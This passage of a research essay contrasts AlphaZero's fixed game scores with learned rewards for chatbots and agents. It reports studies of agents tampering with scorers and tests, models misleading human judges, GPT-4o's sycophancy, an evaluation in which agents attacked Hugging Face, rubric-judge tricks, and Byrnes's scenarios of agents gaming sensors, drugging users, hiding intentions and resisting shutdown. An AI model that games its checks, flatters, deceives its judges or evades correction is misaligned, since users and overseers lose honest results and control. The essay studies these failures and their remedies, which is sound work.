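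| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Counting them as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. From other benchmark scores and the general trend, METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

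The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 20 solely because of whether someone checked how the model passed. A developer who looked only at the scorer's output would see the bottom row.

### What it takes to seal the environment

The obvious remedy is to put the scorer out of the agent's reach, which would restore the closed action space of a game. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives some evidence that this would help. In METR's tests, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this visibility made the function easier to bypass, but the second set of tasks was also harder and used different software around the model.

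Experiments on the remedies themselves are more direct:

| Measure | Cheating before | Cheating after | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected scorer, stricter checks and less file access (Thaman, 13 models) | 6.5% | 0.8% | Success 83.2% before, 82.8% after |
| Hidden tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Up to 76% | Near zero | Performance falls |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5, single functions) | 92% | 1% | No significant change |
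| Option to stop and call for a person (Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5, software projects) | 54% | 9% | Small loss |

Thaman's result is the most encouraging, because the protections cut cheating by nearly nine-tenths with almost no drawbacks. Thaman modelled the unprotected version on common practice, in which the files used for grading are often stored where the agent can read them, so a good deal of current cheating may be easy to prevent.

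Hiding the tests has a greater drawback, because agents, like programmers, use tests to find their own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance. Read-only access stops the tampering, but the agent can still write code that fits a faulty test and ignores the description. Hiding checks may also encourage shortcuts. In Thaman's longer tasks, shortcuts became much more common at the fifth step, the first that the agent could not check for itself. Thaman attributes this to the agent having more reason to produce something that merely looks finished when it cannot confirm its work.

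An evaluation's containment also has to withstand the agent inside it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. An evaluation of this kind has to give agents the skills and tools that make them difficult to contain. Go doesn't have this problem, because getting better at Go doesn't make a program any more able to act outside the game.

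Many agents could not do their jobs if they were sealed off. Thaman's agents had no network access, but an agent that books travel, answers customers or manages a company's email has to act on the outside world, where some of its actions cannot be undone. The people who judge its work are often the people it deals with. In one of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a customer service agent was supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance. Some models left the link out more often when the customer was angry. The setting had no off-limits files, and the scorer could not be isolated from the agent because the scorer was the customer.

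Kumar and colleagues expected that agents would commonly be able to influence their feedback in important uses of reinforcement learning, especially when it comes from people. Explicit instructions against the relevant exploit reduced cheating in every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated anyway. But the researchers wrote those instructions knowing which exploit they had planted, and they expect a smaller effect in real use, where nobody knows every exploit.

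Developers could instead seal only the training environment, so that the model never earns a reward for tampering, and then use the model in unsealed environments. Nobody has established how well the good behavior would carry over. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming they saw came from exploits rewarded in training and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces. If it came mostly from rewarded exploits, training environments without exploits would remove much of the problem.

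Sealing the scorer can therefore guarantee, as the rules of chess do, that nothing the agent does to the computer changes the score. Unlike the rules of chess, a sealed scorer can still be wrong. A sealed test with a mistake in it still rewards the wrong code, and a sealed reward model still overrates the same answers as before. To fix those errors, someone has to look at what the agent produced and correct the scorer.

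Cheating is harder to detect on complex work. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts of successful cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on single functions but only 42–65% on software projects, partly because some of the cheating models gave plausible reasons for code that broke the instructions. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report. It would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

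## Reward models retrained on fresh human judgements

For most chatbot tasks, people have to find the reward model's errors themselves. They can judge the optimized model's current outputs, and developers can retrain the reward model on those judgements, as Ryan proposed in the LessWrong debate about KataGo. As in self-play, the labelled outputs are ones that optimization has favoured, but the labels come from people, who are slow and can be wrong.

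### Weekly relabelling at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic tested the idea on a chatbot with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the model about any task they liked and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. The team used these choices for RLHF. The crowdworkers then talked to the newly trained chatbot, and the team added their new choices to the earlier data and retrained the reward model and the chatbot on the larger set. They repeated this cycle roughly every week for about five weeks.

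Bai and colleagues used the cycle because they lacked data on high-scoring replies. They had split an earlier data set in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a chatbot against one of them. The two reward models gave the chatbot similar scores for the first 150,000 or so training samples. After that, the one it was training against scored it higher than the other did. An optimized chatbot produces high-scoring replies, so labels on its replies supply the missing data. Reinforcement learning also makes a chatbot's replies more alike, so the team kept several versions in use at once to vary the data.

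Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots on equal amounts of data to separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels. One used 44,000 comparisons of replies from the original model. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from a model that gave the best of several replies (usually 16), and 15,000 from the weekly chatbots. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot. This agrees with the Atari experiments, in which passive agents recovered once they could train on some of their own play. But the judges came from the same pool as the labellers, so the test could not reveal errors that this pool shares.

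The weekly cycle did not make the reward model accurate at high scores. Its scores for the final chatbot predicted a much larger improvement than crowdworkers reported, although much of the gap arose because the test prompts were unlike the crowdworkers' conversations. The final reward model also had more trouble telling good replies apart. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the original model's replies, but on only 67% of comparisons between the weekly chatbots' replies.

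Retraining on fresh labels also leaves gaps wherever nobody collects labels. To gather data on harmful requests, the team had crowdworkers provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of a good response to such a request. An early chatbot learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The weekly data contained none of these harmfulness comparisons.

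### Twenty-two thousand comparisons

The five weeks produced 22,000 comparisons. AlphaZero played that many training games of chess in about 16 seconds, and 2,000 times as many in its nine hours of training. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons in total, and AlphaZero played that many games in two minutes. These counts understate the difference in training data, because each game also gave the network a search result to learn from at every move.

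Bai and colleagues relied on about 30 regular crowdworkers and aimed to pay them well above California's minimum wage, but they do not give a total cost. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated relabelling effective but expensive and time-consuming.

The labels were also noisy. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If every comparison has a right answer, and the two groups make mistakes equally often and independently, each group is right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of nine such people would be right about 95% of the time, so a developer can reduce this kind of noise by paying for more labels.

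Voting does not remove an error that most labellers share. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. If nine workers vote for such a reply, their votes still train the chatbot to invent links. The reward models also favoured fluent falsehoods. In one test, they scored a confident, inaccurate account of American presidential elections far above an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback does not properly penalize errors that are subtle enough.

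### People who judge worse after training

Training on human feedback can also make a model's errors harder for people to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

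Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

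They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. For each task they sampled 250 questions. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
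|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved their outputs more often. The judges took care, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds).

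The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, although it had never seen those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, so the judges relied on tests more. Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the models for outputs that were actually correct. This made the models more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

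These models had 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the judges had little time. With only ten judges, the programming result was barely statistically significant. Wen and colleagues also did not retrain the reward model on the new judgements, but a developer would use judgements like these in the next round of relabelling. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time. If each of nine people is right 41.5% of the time, independently, their majority is right only about 30% of the time, so taking the majority of more judges makes the labels less accurate. AlphaZero's labels cannot degrade this way, because a game's result does not depend on how convincing the moves look.

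### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same problem affected ChatGPT users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it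 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users who have just been flattered are poor judges of flattery, so their ratings may not correct a reward model that favors it. This is a problem even though the ratings are fresh, come from the people the answers are for, and cover what the model actually produces. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users had the same weakness, and those users liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

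By the second day after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, but the people supplying the reward signal often did not recognize the error. Who does the labelling therefore matters as much as how recent the labels are.

### Training an opponent for the reward model

Instead of waiting for a chatbot to stumble on an exploit, developers can train a model to look for one, as researchers did with KataGo. The difficulty is that no rule of the game confirms that the attack worked. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as a substitute. Their adversary is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning to write answers y with a high value of

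R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y) if R₁(y) > T, and R₁(y) − C otherwise.

R₁ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack. R₂ is the score from the second reward model, and T is the average R₁ score of the original chatbot's answers to the same prompt. λ is usually above 1, and C is large enough that an answer below the threshold T always gets a lower reward than one above it. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 2 on both models gets a reward of −2, while one that scores 2 on the target and −3 on the second model gets 8. The adversary therefore learns to write answers that score high on the target and low on the second model.

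Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled attacks by preferring an ordinary answer to the one that the reward model scored higher. An ordinary policy trained for three times as long as was useful produced successful attacks only 18–24% of the time. The successful attacks included an answer that repeated the prompt, one with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and one without punctuation.

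The method then labels these answers without human judges. It pairs each successful attack with an above-average answer from the original chatbot and marks the ordinary answer as preferred. This works only if strong disagreement between reward models signals a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues checked this using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the adversary's answers, so disagreement is a useful label only for extreme cases.

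They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attacks no longer succeeded. A chatbot trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained in the usual way. The process took about three times as much computation (672 GPU-hours instead of 224). But in experiments with a synthetic gold reward, the chatbot's peak quality rose only slightly. Adversarial training mostly postponed the decline, whereas extra search makes AlphaZero stronger.

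Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any answer that both reward models overrate. Their tests also give reason for caution about relying on a third model instead. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, but a 405-billion-parameter language model acting as judge confirmed only 24%. Part of the difference may come from a stricter rule for the AI judge, which had to prefer the same answer when the order of the answers was reversed, but Bukharin and colleagues think the attacks may also fool AI judges.

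In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), chatbots trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to the original model, and an AI judge preferred their answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another, the detector, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. Developers then lower the reward for suspicious answers. An attacker trained to cheat on coding tasks also became more sycophantic without being rewarded for it, and a detector trained on one kind of task helped with others. This transfer is encouraging because KataGo, after learning to resist one ring attack, lost to variants of it.

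*HARVE* (2026) offers a repair that needs no further training. It collected 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers covering 13 known patterns of exploitation, and found severe failures on some patterns in all eight reward models tested. These models score an answer by projecting their internal representation of it onto a fixed vector. HARVE finds the directions in which exploitative answers differ from good ones and removes them from that vector. The method still requires someone to have recognized examples of exploitation first.

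### AI judges and rubrics

Developers can also replace the human labellers with a language model, which can judge as many fresh answers as the developers need. The common method since 2025 is to give this judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as satisfied. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training this way improved results on rubric-based evaluations and on tasks with checkable answers.

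Simple tricks can fool the judge. During early training for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following instructions, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The developers trained a better judge, raising its F1 agreement with human graders from 0.515 to 0.656, where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria that told the judge to look for such tricks. They report that this solved the problem, though people had already noticed the trick in question.

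*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) measures the exploitation that remains. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies, which had no part in the training, graded the same answers by the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members.

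| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria. Nearly two-thirds of the credits the model gained late in training were wrong. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training selects. Training with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave the same pattern.

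The judges made mundane errors. They accepted an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that covered the right topic without making the required statement. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. A better judge thus allowed more optimization before the decline, as a larger proxy did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

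Improving the judge did not solve everything, because the rubric can be incomplete. Even with the strong judge, panels that followed the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria tested whether something was present, so longer answers with more claims scored higher, and they would have done so even with a perfect judge of these rubrics.

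Developers may at least be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same model was to write them without it. This difference in likelihood shrank as the answers improved by the panel's standard, and stopped shrinking at about the point where they stopped improving. Measuring it requires no outside judge, but it has been compared only with the judgements of a panel that also makes errors.

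Two other projects confirm that the problem is current. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training judge with a stronger judge, interprets the growing gap between them as reward hacking, and proposes a one-line change to the reward to reduce it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how training exploits them. The first approach needs a stronger judge and the second needs a known bias, and neither is available for an error that nobody has noticed.

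### Which errors survive relabelling

The fourth inference, that training corrects the errors search exploits, depends on true labels for the outputs the search chose. Relabelling has people judge those outputs, and most of their labels are true where they can see what is wrong. Nobody needs expertise to reject "The the the the the the" or an answer that repeats the question. Repeated relabelling can remove errors like these, and the gain Bai and colleagues measured suggests that even a few thousand labels a week are useful.

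Relabelling also selects for errors that labellers cannot see. Suppose a reward model has 20 kinds of exploitable error, of which labellers recognize 18. In each round, the chatbot finds the kind that currently scores highest. If labellers recognize it, retraining removes it. If they don't, they approve it, the new reward model scores it at least as highly as before, and the chatbot keeps exploiting it. If the kinds come up in random order, the chatbot reaches one that labellers miss after six repairs on average. The labellers are then satisfied, and the developer's records show rising scores and approval.

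Self-play similarly missed KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups of stones, but an outside opponent could expose them by winning a game under exact rules, a result everyone had to accept. An outsider who disagrees with the labellers about a chatbot's answer can only argue that they are wrong, unless the answer can be checked some other way.

More time, more expertise or a third party's view can often reveal errors that human judges would otherwise miss, as happened with GPT-4o. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, three to five readers with no time limit established the true answers, and such readers could have labelled the training data too. Researchers are also trying to help people judge with AI-written critiques, tests and debates, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most of this work had not tested errors that are hard to see. Careful labels take longer and cost more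 than the ones Anthropic collected, so a developer who needs them would get fewer than Anthropic's 22,000 in five weeks.

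## Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn rewards from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes training agents on rewards based on the measured results of their actions instead of people's opinions of those actions. It is the most explicit plan for extending AlphaZero's approach to the open world. David Silver helped create AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay is a preprint of a book chapter and reports no experiments.

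Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward, but not open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Language models cope with open-ended tasks because they learn from human text, but Silver and Sutton think relying on that text also keeps them from going far beyond what people already know.

### Rewards from measured results

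Silver and Sutton object to RLHF because raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert rating a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will taste. Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from the environment, and they count a report from someone who has eaten the cake as grounded. If raters don't see the merit of a new strategy, they mark it down and the agent never learns it. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives an example from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators took for a mistake but that proved key to winning. Human raters might have trained AlphaGo not to play it, which is another way Karpathy's imagined AlphaGo could have failed.

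In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and steps. If they want to learn Spanish, it might depend on exam results. Optimization happens at two levels. The agent pursues these measured signals, while a slower process adjusts how the signals determine the reward to increase the user's reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can support a great deal of independent learning.

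The agent would also learn a world model to plan with. A health assistant might predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would change the user's sleep, then correct the model after observing the results.

The network that computes the reward is a reward model, but it has two advantages over the usual kind. Its inputs include measurements, which eloquent text does not change, and it keeps training on the agent's latest behavior.

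### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that intends to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it confirmed that it had hired six cofounders, four of them from DeepMind.

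The fullest description of the method comes from an investor, Sequoia Capital. Its *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes an agent that has no pre-training, does not imitate anyone, and learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". It does not specify what the agent would be rewarded for. The quoted phrase suggests an artificial environment, where designers could supply exact scores and unlimited fresh episodes, as in a game. But they would have to write scores that reward what they want, and what the agent learned might not hold outside that environment.

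Sutton has instead cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their view that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations from real experience. On this view, no simulator can teach an agent everything, so the rewards, like the experience, have to come from outside it.

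### The fitness assistant

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposed rewards would make such an agent dangerous. He starts with specification gaming, also called reward gaming.

His main example is the request to improve the user's fitness. To see how it could play out, suppose that the network has settled on a daily reward of

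r = k/10,000 + s/8 + (70 − h)/20,

where k is the number of steps on a wearable tracker, s is hours of sleep and h is the resting heart rate, with separate devices measuring sleep and heart rate. The numbers here are invented, but the tricks are Byrnes's. The assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to lengthen their sleep. A shaker that registers two steps a second produces 172,800 a day.

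| What the assistant does | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Heart rate | Reward | Reward if steps count only up to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 6.5 | 72 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Coaches the user well for months | 9,000 | 7.5 | 64 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Puts the tracker on a shaker | 172,800 | 6.5 | 72 | 17.99 | 1.71 |
| Uses the shaker and sedates the user | 172,800 | 16 | 72 | 19.18 | 2.90 |

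The shaker earns eight times as much reward as good coaching and takes an afternoon to set up. The user complains, and the network learns to give no extra reward for steps beyond 10,000. Coaching now earns more than the shaker alone, but less than the shaker combined with sedation. After another complaint, the network stops rewarding sleep beyond eight hours, which cuts the reward for the combination to 1.90. The assistant could then add a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart without improving fitness. At 55 beats a minute the reward is 2.75, which is again more than coaching earns.

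Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer that user feedback would steer the network away from such rewards. He imagines a network that sets the weights on 100 measured signals, and calls the set of possible weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting rewards some dangerous behavior, user feedback cannot steer the network to a safe one. For example, any positive weight on steps rewards using the shaker, and a weight of zero gives up the information that steps provide. Making the user's feedback part or all of the reward would give the agent a reason to control the feedback, because it could get more reward by forcing or manipulating the user into pressing "good" than by behaving well.

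One commenter thought that human feedback would correct the behavior in these examples early, while the AI was still forming its values and too weak to coerce anyone. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing the queen is bad, but later learns to sacrifice it when that wins. An agent that explores well enough to run a company would likewise revise its early lessons once it could carry out a strategy that earned more reward.

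This makes the agent's powers as important as its reward. An assistant that can only send messages cannot sedate anyone, and a user who wants to be fit will ignore advice to buy a paint shaker. Limiting what an agent can do therefore protects users, though not against persuasion. But Silver and Sutton want agents that operate computers and laboratory equipment on their own, and their hopes for scientific discovery depend on that autonomy.

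The assistant's tricks would be impossible in a game, because AlphaZero is rewarded for winning itself and no legal move can change how the game is scored. The assistant is rewarded for readings that usually accompany fitness, and it can affect the devices that produce them. It also has far less data. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, and a single user would need about 120,000 years to supply that many days of data. A company with a million users could collect them in 44 days, but the effects of a training plan take months to appear, and one person's results are imperfect evidence about another's.

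### Plans that no reward has tested

A planning agent has to choose a plan before it receives the reward, so it scores plans with a learned value function, as AlphaZero does with v. The true reward corrects the function's predictions only after the agent has acted. Byrnes points out that these predictions are least reliable for plans unlike anything the agent has tried, and that people want such an agent to come up with inventive plans. If the predictions lead the agent to pursue something other than the intended reward, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

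His clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because the idea seems bad to them, even though their brains would respond to it with a strong reward. Some opioid addicts even take naltrexone, in effect editing their own reward system to match their values. This is admirable in a person, but an agent that edits its own reward is a serious problem for a programmer who relies on that reward to control it.

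Trying the plan corrects most misjudgements, as in the Atari example. The correction comes too late if the plan was to copy the agent beyond its developers' control or to rewrite its reward function. Ordinary harms can be irreversible too. The fitness assistant might recommend hard interval training to someone with an undiagnosed heart condition, and no later update would help that person. Retraining the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would not undo the attack either.

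Suppose an assistant tries ten new plans a week, and one new plan in 1,000 is irreversibly harmful but gets a high score from the value function. The chance that the assistant tries at least one such plan within a year is about 41%. Learning from results reduces the errors that the agent can survive and repeat, but it cannot prevent the first error of a new kind. When AlphaZero trained on Go, one side lost every game, but the losses did no lasting harm because the next game began on an empty board.

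Silver and Sutton say one safety benefit of their plan is that the reward function can be corrected over time. If an agent makes paperclips and people show concern, the reward function could change before paperclip production consumes the Earth's resources. They compare this to people who set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver makes the same case, but says he does not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remains. The essay also suggests that the time physical experiments take may limit how fast AI can improve itself. Slow experiments also delay the evidence that a reward is wrong.

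Correction also works only if the agent allows it. Today developers train an agent, watch what it does, turn it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for a good while and to earn a lot of money. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the intervention and prepare for it. Such an agent might hide its intentions until nobody could turn it off. Earlier fixes could make matters worse, because developers would train away the visible warning signs and believe they had solved the problem.

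Byrnes is less worried about today's chatbots, which get much of their decent behavior from first learning to imitate human text. The superlearner that Sequoia Capital describes would skip that step. AlphaZero also began with random parameters, but the rules of the game fully defined winning. A superlearner would have nothing comparable from which to learn how to treat people, except its reward. Byrnes thinks people get this from social drives in the brain's own reward system, which nobody yet understands well enough to copy. He still thinks a good reward function probably exists, since some clever and ambitious people are also kind.

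He considers a simpler remedy, rewarding the agent only for short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would remove much of the motive to gain control over the user, but it would also remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive to Silver and Sutton.

### What continual learning and patient judges can fix

The best reply to the worry about untested plans is that an agent that never stops learning can train on every novel situation once it has been in it. Byrnes makes this point in response to a commenter who wanted him to say more about how values generalize from past rewards. He sees two exceptions, which are irreversible actions and situations that the agent deliberately avoids. The commenter adds that a sufficiently coherent agent would protect its values from further change, and that it would eventually work on problems where people could not judge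 the results. Byrnes agrees that both are serious difficulties.

When actions are reversible and their results can be measured, though, the evidence supports Silver and Sutton's proposal, since even the passive agents recovered once they could train on some of their own play.

People can also judge results that they could not have produced. Another commenter hoped that reward hacking would hold back AI progress until somebody solved it, since an agent that games its reward would write impressive papers that are wrong and code that doesn't work. Byrnes answered that developers could give a person a reward button and tell them to press it only when they are sure the project succeeded. People know whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. If the project is to earn a billion dollars, the owner can check the bank account and wait a while before pressing. The commenter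 objected that human grading would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the AI would do the whole project and the person would judge only the final result.

The button resembles the final result of a game in AlphaZero's training, because the label arrives once the outcome is visible. It avoids relying on judges who have three minutes to assess an argument. But it gives only one label per project, and building a billion-dollar company takes far longer than playing a game of chess. Byrnes assumes that future algorithms will learn from such rare rewards, and acknowledges that nobody has invented them yet.

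He also offers the button as a way to make money, not to make AI safe. It works until the agent can seize the button, which developers might delay by guarding it heavily. He thinks it would fail for research on AI safety, where experts still disagree after years of argument and an agent would learn to produce whatever convinced the person holding the button. The commenter was more hopeful because, in many fields, checking a solution is easier than finding one.

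The same commenter attributed AlphaZero's success to plentiful self-play and to games being easy to make unhackable, which together let reinforcement learning reach superhuman strength without the vast computation that evolution used to produce animals. The commenter thought mathematics was similar but programming was not, citing cheating by models such as o3. Byrnes disputed the comparison with evolution because a person learns within one lifetime, in the real world, with modest computation. He thought past successes came in tidy domains because existing algorithms were too weak for anything else. He expected better algorithms to learn from little data and carry out a new plan correctly the first time, as the engineers of the moon landing did.

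The commenter conceded the point about lifetimes but still disagrees with Byrnes about whether developers can build very capable agents without first solving reward hacking. Neither side treats AlphaZero as evidence that an agent will behave well when it can reach its own score. If Byrnes is right, the lack of an unhackable score will not slow developers in building powerful agents.

Another participant in the discussion expected developers to patch reward hacking well enough for every case they test, but expected the patches to fail in more extreme cases. The outcome would then depend on how capable the agents are when the patches fail. If the patches fail early, companies have to invest in a proper solution before going further. If they hold until AI systems can do reliable safety research, those systems can help find one. The participant feared that the patches would fail in between, when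 agents can already automate the development of more powerful AI but their safety research still can't be trusted.
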